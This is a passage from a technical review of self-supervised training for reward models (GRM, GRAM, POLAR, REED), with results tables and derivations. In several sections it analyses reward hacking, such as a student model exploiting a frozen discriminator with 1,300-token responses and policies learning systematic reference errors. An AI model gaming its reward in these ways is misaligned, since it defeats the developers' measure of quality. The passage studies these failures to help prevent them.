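The SFT version is close to ordinary next-token training. If the head gives a 100-token response a log probability of −100, then $\beta\log\pi$ is −10 and the loss is 10.0. This adds 0.1 to the total, compared with a starting Bradley–Terry loss of 0.693. At values this negative, the loss is almost exactly $-\beta\log\pi$, so the plain next-token loss has an effective weight of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Yang and colleagues also ran the plain loss, which roughly matched GRM at a weight of 0.001.

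The table gives preference accuracy for reward models built on Gemma 2B and trained on 40,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. In the web-text row, the text loss uses general text instead of the responses.

| Reward model | Similar held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Average of three ordinary models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
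| GRM, DPO | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| GRM, chosen against rejected | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| GRM, SFT | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| GRM, web text | 70.8 | 74.5 | 72.9 |

The gains are larger on the unfamiliar tests. With 400,000 comparisons, the SFT version raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, but only from 72.1% to 73.2% on similar pairs. HHH-Alignment has 221 pairs, so each accuracy figure for it has a standard error of about three percentage points.

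Results on RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, need the same caution. With a seven-billion-parameter model and 40,000 comparisons, a GRM variant with a linear reward head raised the average from 68.2 to 78.3. About 60% of that gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 57.9 to 82.5. But the baseline's reasoning score was very sensitive to small changes in the ordinary loss. Adding a margin lowered it to 43.6, and label smoothing raised it to 79.7. Part of GRM's gain may therefore reflect a baseline that happened to score low on reasoning.

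Other groups had mixed results. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, added the SFT loss to ordinary reward models of two sizes. The RewardBench average rose from 74.1 to 77.4 at eight billion parameters but fell from 72.8 to 71.2 at three billion. Wu and Choudhury included a similar loss among DIAL's baselines, and it raised accuracy in three of 15 tests and lowered it in ten. With ten labelled examples, it lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 points, whereas Yang and colleagues found that GRM helped more when comparisons were scarce. Yang's smallest training set had 8,000 comparisons, so the two findings may apply to different amounts of data. In the DIAL tests, predicting the target domain's text instead was no more reliable.

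### Optimising a policy against GRM

Yang and colleagues measured gold reward with a fixed reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done. Their model had seven billion parameters and was trained on all of Unified-Feedback. They used it to label 20,000 comparisons, then trained the reward models under test on those comparisons.

The first experiment used best-of-n sampling on 1,000 prompts, with n up to 405. With seven-billion-parameter reward models, the gold score rose from zero to about 1.5 under GRM and about 0.5 under the ordinary model. For some baselines, the gold score levelled off or fell once n passed about 150.

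PPO was a harder test because they removed the KL penalty. With the ordinary reward models, gold reward began to fall early while the models' own scores rose, whereas with GRM both rose. GPT-4o compared the policies trained against GRM and the ordinary reward model on 100 prompts, and preferred the GRM policy by 68 to 27 with the two-billion-parameter reward model and by 73 to 21 with the larger one. GRM also still performed well in best-of-n and PPO after they flipped a quarter of the training labels.

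This is better evidence than benchmark accuracy, but the PPO runs lasted one pass over 20,000 prompts, which may have been too short for GRM's gold reward to start falling. The larger reward models also started from Mistral 7B Instruct, as the gold model did, judging by its name. A loss that holds features near their pretrained state could therefore bring a reward model closer to this gold model than to human judgement. That can't fully explain GRM's benefit, because GRM also helped the Gemma reward models, which started from a different model.

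### Does the text have to come from the policy?

GRM predicts text from the preference data, so the extra task helps without any policy samples. Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the responses with an equal amount of general text from web pages, scientific papers and books. With 400,000 comparisons, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 79.2%, compared with 79.8% for standard GRM and 73.4% for the ordinary model. With 40,000 comparisons, the general text gave half of GRM's gain on HHH-Alignment and nearly all of it on MT-Bench. Since unrelated text works this well, most of the benefit probably comes from preserving features the model had already learned. Matching the text to the task may matter more when labels are scarce.

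The theory behind GRM does have a place for samples from a model, but the method leaves it out. Yang and colleagues start from a reward model that must fit its labels while an adversarial policy tries to earn high scores. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ towards a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the most the adversary can earn on a prompt is

$$\beta\log\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

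With $\beta = 1$ and two equally likely responses, the value is 0 if both score 0, and 4.3 if one scores 5 instead. Training the reward model to keep this value low relative to the scores of the chosen responses would directly discourage isolated overrated responses. But estimating the sum requires sampling responses from the reference model for every prompt, which Yang and colleagues judged too inefficient.

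GRM instead writes the adversary's best policy in terms of the reward, which turns the penalty into an SFT loss on that policy. It then replaces the adversary with the retained language-model head. The loss therefore no longer acts directly on the scores, and the language-model head can learn to predict the chosen responses while the reward head still overrates others. The GRM paper also reports a loss that raised the chosen responses' scores and ignored the sum, but with 40,000 comparisons it gave no overall improvement. The full version would use samples from a changing policy to lower scores that are too high, which text prediction can't do, but nobody appears to have tested it on such samples.

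### GRAM: writing two answers before judging them

GRAM changes the reward model's output as well as its training. An ordinary reward model, which Wang and colleagues call *discriminative*, gives each response a score. GRAM is a *generative* reward model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the token A or B to indicate which is better. To score a single response, it compares that response with a reference answer in both orders and averages the two probabilities that the response is better.

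Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to write both responses, without being told which is better:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\log\pi(y_a\mid x)-\log\pi(y_b\mid x,y_a)$$

The second term trains the reward model to predict one answer given another. Wang and colleagues expect this to teach the model how answers to the same prompt relate. Removing the term lowered the RewardBench score by 1.9 points.

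The second stage trains the model to choose between A and B, with *label smoothing*. Smoothing sets the target probability for the correct token below 1. If $Z_a$ and $Z_b$ are the model's raw outputs for the two tokens and A is correct, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(Z_a-Z_b)+\epsilon\,(Z_a-Z_b)$$

The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalises large gaps. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2.

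With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 400,000 comparisons, GRAM averaged 85.1 on RewardBench, compared with 80.0 for an ordinary generative reward model and 74.1 for a discriminative one. Of GRAM's 11.0-point gain over the discriminative model, 5.9 points come from switching to the generative format, which involves no unlabelled text.

Wang and colleagues report enough results for their three-billion-parameter model to separate the other two ingredients.

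| RewardBench average | No label smoothing | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| Pretraining | 82.1 | 83.6 |

Pretraining on text prediction adds 3.3 or 3.4 points and smoothing adds 1.4 or 1.5, whether or not the other is used. In a separate test, removing the pretraining stage lowered the score by 3.9 points. If that figure is for the eight-billion-parameter model, smoothing contributed about 1.2 points of its 5.1-point gain over the generative baseline. Pretraining would then account for roughly three-quarters of that gain and a third of the gain over the discriminative baseline.

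The unlabelled text was the same 400,000 response pairs with the preferences removed, so the pretraining gain came without any new text. A summarisation experiment is more relevant to policy samples because it varied how closely the text matched the task. Each pretrained model was pretrained on 100,000 unlabelled pairs and then trained on 5,000 labelled summary comparisons. Accuracy was 56.5% with no pretraining, 67.4% after pretraining on text that excluded summaries, 71.6% with a general mixture and 74.7% with summaries only. Text without summaries therefore accounted for 10.9 points of the 18.2-point gain, and matching the text to the task added the other 7.3. This is the best sign so far that policy samples could improve on generic text, but summaries differ from other text far more obviously than one policy's answers differ from another's.

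GRAM also did well under optimisation. In best-of-n with up to 244 responses, the score from a separate reward model, trained on AlpacaFarm's preferences, fell at large n for the baselines but largely held up for GRAM. After PPO, the policy trained against GRAM had a length-corrected win rate of 11.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 7.9% for the generative baseline with smoothing and 4.1% for the discriminative model with GRM's loss. Wang and colleagues also plot a "proxy" score in the best-of-n test, but it comes from another reward model, not the one choosing the responses. Their curves can therefore show a fall in quality, but not how far GRAM's own scores had drifted from it.

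### Masked language models as judges

Masked prediction has also returned in reward models, as a way to compute the reward. *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first has a language model write two explanations, one assuming the response is correct and one assuming it is incorrect. With each explanation, BERT or a similar model then fills one blank with "Yes" or "No", according to whether the response is correct. The reward is the higher of the two probabilities of "Yes".

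The explanations account for the advantage. On three unfamiliar test sets, BERT's accuracy averaged 50.6% without them, about the same as guessing, and 60.4% with them. A Bradley–Terry reward model with eight billion parameters averaged 57.6%. In dialogue, GPT-4o preferred policies trained against the masked model with explanations to those trained against a Bradley–Terry model in 55% to 61% of non-tied comparisons. Ning and colleagues didn't measure gold reward during optimisation. Taking the higher probability is also risky, because a wrong answer with a convincing defence could score well.

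This method shows that a small masked model can judge responses when given a good explanation, but it adds little to the case for learning from unlabelled responses. Its training task is to fill in a verdict that comes from labelled pairs, so it never uses masked prediction to learn how the policy writes.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a reward model by masked or next-token prediction on samples from the current policy. The nearest experiments use a fixed collection of text. One can still work out how much such samples have to teach. The average next-token loss on a policy's responses is

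$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log\pi_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)\big]=H(\pi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{LM}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{LM}}$ is the reward model's language-model head and $H(\pi)$ is the policy's own randomness, which no amount of training can remove. If the head still matches the SFT model, the second term is the KL divergence that PPO penalises. Suppose it has reached 10 on responses of 200 tokens, and the policy's randomness contributes 1 per token. Then only 0.05 of a loss of 1.05 per token is left to learn, or about 5%.

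The reward model can therefore learn almost nothing from the samples at the start of policy training, and more as the policy drifts. Even when the average change is small, a few tokens can change a lot, such as those that open a flattering reply or begin a list, and the features might learn to represent these habits. The loss would also train the text-prediction head to imitate the policy's flaws without lowering the reward model's scores for them.

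A fair test of whether the source of the text matters would train one version of GRM with no text loss and three that also predict web text, SFT responses or policy samples, respectively. Those three would use equal amounts of text, and all four would train for the same number of steps. An outside judge would then pick the better response in pairs of the policy's latest responses, and each version would be scored on how often it picks the same one.

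## Learning to tell which policy wrote a response

GRM and GRAM learn from the words of a response. Another self-supervised target is the identity of the model that wrote it, which developers know without human labeling. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on this target with text from 184 language models, a method they call Policy Discriminative Learning (POLAR). Policies trained against POLAR improved more than policies trained against much larger conventional reward models. But POLAR scores a response by comparing it with a reference answer, and much of its advantage comes from having that answer.

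### Why compare policies instead of judging responses

Dou and colleagues object to preference labels partly because annotators disagree and good labels are expensive. They also argue that any standard for ranking responses has an opposite that reverses the ranking. For example, one person wants short answers and another wants long ones, so no set of comparisons can cover every standard. They wanted a pretraining task that doesn't favor any standard, just as next-token prediction prepares a language model for tasks that nobody has yet specified.

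Their alternative comes from the mathematics of policy training. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ towards an initial policy, the best possible policy against a reward $r$ is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

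With $\beta=1$, a response that the target policy writes ten times as often as the initial policy does earns 2.3 points more than one that both write equally often. Every reward therefore implies a target policy. Dou and colleagues conclude that a reward model can work as a "policy discriminator", which estimates how close the policy that wrote a response is to the target policy and gives responses from closer policies higher scores.

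The identity holds for bad rewards as well as good ones, so it doesn't show that the target is worth copying. Developers no longer have to judge individual responses during pretraining, but they still have to choose a target.

### A training triple

For each prompt, Dou and colleagues draw two models at random from their pool. The first writes two responses, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the second writes one, $b_1$. The reward model reads the prompt with $a_1$ as the reference and scores the other two responses. Training reuses the Bradley–Terry loss, with the response from the same model in place of the one an annotator preferred:

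$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b_1)\big)$$

Suppose the prompt is "At high altitude, water boils". Model A's first continuation, "at a lower temperature, so pasta takes longer", becomes the reference. Its second is "below 100 °C because the pressure is lower". Model B continues "at a higher temperature because the air is thin". If the reward model gives A's second continuation a score of 1.5 and B's continuation 0.5, the loss is 0.313. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.313.

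Here the loss favours the correct continuation by chance. If the random draw had put model B first, the reference and its match would both have been wrong, and the loss would have trained the reward model to score the correct continuation lower. The contrastive losses on labelled pairs were used alongside annotators' choices, but POLAR's pretraining has no such signal.

One can work out what this loss teaches. If the pool is large enough to treat the two models as independent draws, the scores that minimise it are, up to a constant for each reference,

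$$r^*(x,y_{\text{ref}},y)=\log\frac{P(y\mid x,y_{\text{ref}})}{P(y\mid x)}$$

The numerator is the chance that the model behind the reference writes $y$, and the denominator is the chance that a random model from the pool writes it. The reward for a trait depends on how strongly it identifies the author, whether or not the trait relates to quality.

Suppose half the models answer correctly 90% of the time and the rest 50% of the time. Independently of accuracy, half the models use bulleted lists in 90% of answers and the rest in 10%. If the reference is correct and has a list, a correct answer scores 0.29 points more than a wrong one, but an answer with a list scores 1.52 points more than one without. A wrong answer with a list therefore scores about 1.2 points more than a correct answer without one.

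*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes classifiers that accurately identify which model wrote a text, even on unfamiliar prompts. Much of the signal is in word choice, though accuracy stayed above 90% after the texts were rephrased or translated. A reward model could do well at POLAR's pretraining task by learning the same patterns.

### The pool of models and the human labels

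The pool contains 53 base models, 53 chat models and 78 training checkpoints of another base model, InternLM3-8B-base. Most prompts are openings of ordinary pretraining texts, up to 1,024 tokens long, which the models continued for up to 4,096 tokens. Chat models' answers to instructions make up only 0.04 trillion of the 3.6 trillion tokens, about 1%. POLAR therefore learned mainly how models continue documents, although developers use it to score answers.

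Dou and colleagues trained two models, with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, starting from InternLM2.5 language models. They trained the 1.8-billion model on 0.94 trillion tokens, which took about 18,000 GPU-hours, and the 7-billion model on all 3.6 trillion, which took about 160,000. They also trained smaller models of up to a billion parameters and found that doubling the size cuts the loss by about 3%. That loss measures how well the models identify which policy wrote a response, so it doesn't show that their quality judgements improve at the same rate.

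Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the reward model which similarities between responses matter to people. Annotators ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. The best response serves as the reference, and the Bradley–Terry loss trains the reward model to score the second-best above the worst. Dou and colleagues write in the main text that all three responses come from one policy, but they write in the appendix that most prompts came from public preference datasets that already included two responses, and that a stronger model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 generated the third.

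The POLAR paper presents its 150,000 triples as far fewer labels than the "tens of millions" used for other reward models. A table in its appendix lists about 40 million labelled samples for Skywork-Reward-8B, one of the baselines, but the appendix elsewhere gives that model's training set as 80,000 pairs. If the lower figure is right, POLAR used more labels than that baseline.

### Preference accuracy by task

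The main test is RMB, a benchmark of 3,162 questions with responses ranked by preference. Dou and colleagues added questions from real users, with responses that human annotators ranked. POLAR is given the top-ranked response as its reference and has to score the second-ranked response above the third-ranked one. The table gives preference accuracy, in percent, for POLAR-7B, the same model without POLAR pretraining, and Skywork-Reward-27B, a conventional reward model that isn't given the reference.

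| Task | Skywork-27B | POLAR-7B | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 75.9 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| Language processing | 71.3 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Multilingual | 76.9 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Chat | 72.3 | 79.1 | 71.8 |
| Brainstorming | 73.6 | 72.3 | 79.9 |
| Role playing | 70.6 | 67.7 | 70.6 |
| STEM | 54.8 | 81.0 | 77.4 |
| Instruction following | 69.2 | 65.4 | 61.5 |
| Question answering | 62.0 | 80.3 | 76.1 |
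| Creative writing | 56.6 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| Coding | 60.5 | 68.4 | 64.5 |
| Reasoning | 53.9 | 69.2 | 76.9 |
| Average | 72.4 | 76.3 | 76.5 |

Dou and colleagues highlight the gain on STEM questions, from 54.8% to 81.0%. Another conventional model, InternLM2-Reward-20B, reached 60.7% when its prompt included the reference, so the lead over the best baseline is about 20 points, not 26. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 84 STEM questions and 76 creative writing questions, which would give each figure a standard error of four to six points.

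A reference helps a lot on these tasks even without a reward model. Dou and colleagues tested a general-purpose text-embedding model from OpenAI, which measured only how similar each response was to the reference. It reached 72.9% on STEM and 78.1% on creative writing, well above either conventional reward model in that comparison. Its overall average was lower, at 65.5%, so similarity alone isn't enough on other tasks.

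Pretraining had no measurable overall effect on the 7B model's accuracy, which rose on five tasks, fell on six and stayed the same on one. The 1.8B model's average accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.0%.

### Training policies against POLAR

Pretraining mattered more when Dou and colleagues trained policies. They ran PPO on 1.25 million prompts, each with one reference from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3 that no human had checked. The table compares versions of the reward model by their accuracy and by the policy's average score on 20 public benchmarks after training. The policy, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, averaged 56.5 before training.

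| Reward model | Accuracy, 1.8B | Accuracy, 7B | Policy, 1.8B | Policy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 66.3 | – | – | – |
| Labels only, no reference | 63.3 | 70.8 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Labels and reference | 72.6 | 76.5 | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Full POLAR | 74.0 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Adding a reference raised accuracy by 9 and 6 points. Adding pretraining raised the policy's average by 3.2 points with the smaller reward model and 2.4 with the larger, or 52% and 36% of the total gain. So the self-supervised stage seems to improve the reward signal in a way that accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't detect. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also reports an experiment in which the most accurate judge of fixed responses didn't train the best policy.

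The next table gives the benchmark averages for all four policies. WorldPM-72B was the strongest conventional reward model in each case.

| Policy | Before | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

Training the policies to imitate the references barely helped. It raised Qwen2.5-32B by only 1.3 points and left the other two policies slightly worse than before. Access to good answers therefore doesn't explain the gains by itself. Using the references to score the policy's own attempts worked much better.

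But three chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, account for 47% to 62% of POLAR-7B's gain, depending on the policy. Llama's AlpacaEval score went from 23.7 to 72.3. A language model judges the responses on these benchmarks, but Dou and colleagues don't name it or report response lengths. Scores on some tests with fixed answers improved too. Llama rose from 83.4 to 88.4 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but fell from 60.7 to 50.7 on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories.

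Three of the four starting policies, the Llama and both Qwen models, were in the pretraining pool. InternLM3-8B-Instruct wasn't, but the 78 checkpoints came from the base model of the same name. It gained about as much as the others, so membership in the pool may not matter much. A proper test would need a policy from a family absent from the pool. Dou and colleagues also kept POLAR fixed during PPO, so it never trained on responses from the changing policy, which are policy samples in the strict sense.

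### Claims about reward hacking

InternLM's developers describe POLAR on its repository page as "significantly reducing reward hacking". Dou and colleagues argue in the paper that conventional reward models are vulnerable to hacking, but they don't measure how vulnerable POLAR is. They have no gold reward to compare with POLAR's score as training continues.

A discriminator used as a reward may become exploitable if it is not updated as the policy trains. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator to score responses from GPT-5-Chat above those of a smaller student model, and rewarded the student for high scores. When the discriminator was frozen, the student began exploiting it after about 300 steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens. When the researchers kept updating the discriminator on the student's latest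 responses, training remained stable for thousands of steps. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) helps explain the difference. The discriminator rewards whatever distinguishes the teacher's responses from the student responses it was trained on, and those student responses stop being representative as the student changes.

Training against a frozen discriminator can make the policy overshoot the target, even if the discriminator is exactly right at the start. Suppose the initial policy uses lists in 30% of answers and the target in 60%, and the reward equals the log ratio in the formula above. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy uses lists 60% of the time, but with half that weight, it uses them 84% of the time.

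POLAR has two possible protections that Ye and colleagues' frozen discriminator lacked. It was trained on responses from 184 models rather than one student, and it compares each response with a specific reference, so a 1,300-token response should look wrong beside a 50-token reference. Nobody appears to have tested whether these protections are enough.

### From resembling the target to being better

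If the target is better than the policy, moving towards the target improves the policy on average. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) states the same condition for a different reward, based on a reference model that has to be "more mature" than the policy. POLAR's experiments met this condition because the references came from models that were generally much stronger than the policies.

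Telling two policies apart on average isn't enough, because policy training compares one policy's responses with one another. Traits that distinguish two models may not distinguish a policy's good answers from its bad ones. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained small discriminators to separate GPT-5.1's demonstrations from another model's responses. Given one of each, the discriminators scored the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adult audiences and 91% for children. When they used these scores to pick the best of 16 responses from the same model, the chosen response beat a random alternative in only 58% of decided comparisons. They suggest that the 16 responses were too similar for selection to help much. In a 2026 experiment covered in a later section, a reward head trained to tell human captions from a policy's captions scored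 below chance.

Resemblance also includes style. The developers published POLAR-7B's scores for answers to "How many 'r's are there in the word 'strawberry'?", once with a one-sentence reference and once with a reference that spells out the letters. The spelled-out answers are worded slightly differently in the two sets.

| Response | Short reference | Spelled-out reference |
|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 0.69 | −6.71 |
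| Spelled out, correct | −6.48 | −2.01 |
| Short, wrong | −9.52 | −10.82 |
| Spelled out, correct count but wrong final answer | −9.56 | −7.13 |

The correct answers outscore the wrong ones in both columns, which simple text similarity might not achieve. But the same short, correct sentence scores 7.4 points lower when the reference changes style, and its lead over a wrong answer in the reference's style shrinks to 0.4 points. A policy trained on spelled-out references would gain far more by spelling out its answers than it would lose from occasional mistakes of that kind.

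### Poor references and policies that outgrow them

Errors in the references do more harm when the policy can predict them. Suppose 10% of references are wrong. If the errors are random, they only add noise, because a policy that always answers correctly still matches 90% of the references and no other policy can do better. If the references are always wrong about one type of question, a policy that learns the mistake can match all of them and get more reward than one that always answers correctly.

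*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an example of a bad target in a related method, where a student model learns from a teacher's assessment of its responses. One teacher, Qwen3-4B, favoured overlong, repetitive responses, and the student learned to favour them too.

A policy can also become better than its references, even good ones. POLAR's reward depends on closeness to the reference, so a response that is better than the reference may lose points for being different. Fine-tuning doesn't correct this, because the reference is always ranked highest of the three responses, so POLAR never trains on a labelled case where the candidate is better. The accuracy tests don't include such cases either. This problem matters most to developers training the strongest available model, since they have no better model to supply references.

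Dou and colleagues discuss the cost of references but not this limit. They report early signs that a reference from a different prompt with similar reasoning can work, which would lower the cost of references without improving them. The human rankings they already have could help with the limit if they used the second-ranked response as the reference in some triples and trained POLAR to score the best response above the worst. POLAR would then be trained on some examples in which a response differs from its reference because it is better.

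## Learning features from an agent's own experience in simulated control

POLAR's developers had no true reward with which to detect exploitation, and they never trained their reward model on the policy it was scoring. Researchers who work with simulated robots can fix both problems. They write the true reward as a formula, hide it from the learner and later use it to measure the policy's performance. In this setting, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, trained a reward model to predict what happened next in the agent's own unlabelled experience. With only 50 comparisons, two simulated walking robots recovered 62% to 83% of the performance that the true reward produces, compared with 21% and 38% without the extra training. But other simulated control experiments showed that a policy can fail even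 when it is trained on a reward model that orders more than 95% of unseen pairs correctly.

### Comparing short clips of behaviour

A simulated robot observes a state, such as its joint angles and speeds, chooses an action, such as a set of motor torques, and reaches a next state. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher compares two short segments of this behaviour and picks the better one. The reward model scores every step, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to the sums:

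$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s^A_t,a^A_t)-\sum_t r(s^B_t,a^B_t)\Big)$$

If each of 50 steps in segment A scores 0.02 higher than its counterpart in B, the sums differ by 1 and the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.73. The label doesn't show which steps led to the preference. Each step's reward depends only on the current state and action, so the reward model has to learn from the comparisons what an action leads to. In most experiments, the teacher is a program that compares the true rewards of the two segments.

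### Predicting the next state

Metcalf and colleagues call their method REED, for Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics. The reward model encodes the state and the action separately and combines them into features $\varphi(s_t,a_t)$. A linear reward head turns these into a score. A second linear layer, $G$, uses the same features to predict the encoding of the next state. Two further layers compress the prediction into a short vector $\hat y_{t+1}$, and one of them compresses the true next state into $y_{t+1}$. The simpler of two losses, called distillation, is

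$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}=-\cos\big(\hat y_{t+1},\,\mathrm{sg}(y_{t+1})\big)$$

This loss needs no labels because its target comes from the agent's own experience. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people judge outcomes rather than individual actions. If two different sets of torques leave the robot in the same posture, the loss gives them similar features, so a label on one also teaches the reward model about the other.

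Keeping $G$ linear also helps the reward head. Suppose the teacher's reward is a weighted sum $u\cdot z_{t+1}$ of the next state's encoding, and the prediction $G\varphi$ is accurate. Then a head with weights $w=G^{\top}u$ reproduces the reward, because $u\cdot G\varphi=(G^{\top}u)\cdot\varphi$ (ignoring the function that bounds the final score). The head can therefore learn to use the information about outcomes in the features from a few labels.

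The operator sg, for *stop-gradient*, treats the true next state as fixed, so that training moves the prediction towards the target. Without it, training could also move the target to wherever it is easiest to predict. This makes *collapse*, in which every state gets the same encoding, less likely but doesn't rule it out. With identical encodings the cosine is always 1 and the loss reaches its minimum of −1. The alternative is a contrastive loss, which has to pick the true next state out of a batch:

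$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\hat y_{t+1},\mathrm{sg}(y_{t+1}))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k:\,s_k\neq s_{t+1}}\exp\big(\cos(y_{t+1},\hat y_k)/\tau\big)}$$

If all encodings are identical and there are 100 wrong candidates, this loss is log 100, about 4.6, and training can reduce it only by giving different states different encodings. The temperature is 0.005, so a candidate whose cosine similarity is 0.01 higher than another's gets 7.4 times as much weight.

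The reward model and the policy train in alternation. On the walker, a two-legged robot, each round covers 20,000 steps:

1. Train the encoders to predict next states on all the experience the agent has collected so far.
2. Copy the encoders into the reward model, and select the pairs of segments on which its three separately trained networks disagree most.
3. Ask the teacher to label those pairs, and train the reward model on all the labels.
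4. Recompute the reward for the agent's stored experience, and continue training the policy.

Step 4 comes from PEBBLE, an earlier preference-learning algorithm that Metcalf and colleagues extended. Labels for 50 pairs of 50-step segments cover at most 5,000 steps, or 1% of the 500,000 that the walker takes in training. The next-state loss can also use the unlabeled steps.

### Performance under the true reward

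Metcalf and colleagues tested REED on locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and object manipulation tasks from Meta-World. They scored each policy by dividing the true reward it earned by that of a policy trained directly on the true reward, then averaging this ratio over training. Faster learning and better final performance both raise this score, which can exceed 1. The next table gives averages over ten random seeds with an error-free teacher. REED needs a reward network with separate encoders for states and actions, and one column gives the results for that network without the next-state loss.

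| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | New network only | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 50 | 0.21 | – | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker, walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped, walking | 50 | 0.38 | – | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped, walking | 500 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah, running | 50 | 0.35 | – | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah, running | 500 | 0.86 | – | 0.88 | 0.94 |
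| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | collapsed | 0.49 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | collapsed | 0.65 |
| Sweep into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | collapsed | 0.21 |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.41 | collapsed | 0.47 |

The locomotion gains with 50 comparisons are large. On the walker, contrastive REED beat PEBBLE by 0.41, more than five standard errors. The 0.83 for the quadruped comes from the appendix and matches the 2022 workshop paper. The main table lists 0.31 instead, with 0.83 for a rival method, Meta-Reward-Net, so the two values are probably swapped there.

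The abstract's claim that REED performs as well with 50 labels as earlier methods did with 500 is only roughly right. REED with 50 labels beat PEBBLE with 500 on the quadruped, but on the cheetah it reached 0.70 against PEBBLE's 0.86.

On the manipulation tasks, the next-state loss may have contributed nothing. Without it, the new network, which encodes states and actions separately, matched or beat contrastive REED in three of the four rows and nearly matched it in the fourth. Metcalf and colleagues write that the new network doesn't "meaningfully impact" performance. That is true for locomotion, where it scored close to PEBBLE and REED scored far above both. But on the manipulation tasks, most of REED's apparent advantage came from the separate encoding.

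The distillation loss collapsed on these tasks because the states were too similar. The average cosine similarity between observations in the stored experience was 0.9, so giving every observation the same encoding was close to a good solution. With camera images as input, the average was 0.7 and the loss didn't collapse.

Metcalf and colleagues tested whether any self-supervised loss would have worked as well by training the reward model to match each camera image with an altered copy. This task uses the same experience but gives no information about what happens next. Averaged over five label budgets from 50 to 1,000, the walker scored 0.09 with PEBBLE, 0.20 with image matching and 0.43 with the distillation version of REED. The quadruped scored 0.29, 0.50 and 0.64. Image matching gave about a third of REED's gain on the walker and 60% on the quadruped. The control is imperfect because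 image matching trained only the state encoder, so the layers that combine states with actions learned only from the labels.

Wrong labels reduced the benefit of the contrastive loss on some tasks. With 500 comparisons on the quadruped, the contrastive loss added 0.54 when the labels were correct, but only 0.16 when the teacher mislabeled a tenth of them. On the walker, the gain was about the same in both cases.

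The closest test of exploitability was to freeze the finished reward model and train a new policy against it from scratch. New walker policies usually did slightly worse than the policies trained alongside the reward model, and Metcalf and colleagues suspect that the reward model had overfitted to its training experience. New quadruped policies matched or beat the originals when the reward model was trained on at least 200 labels. With more than 200, they also learned faster than a policy trained on the true reward. REED's frozen reward models were better than PEBBLE's, so REED's advantage doesn't depend entirely on the reward model and policy adapting to each other.

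### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

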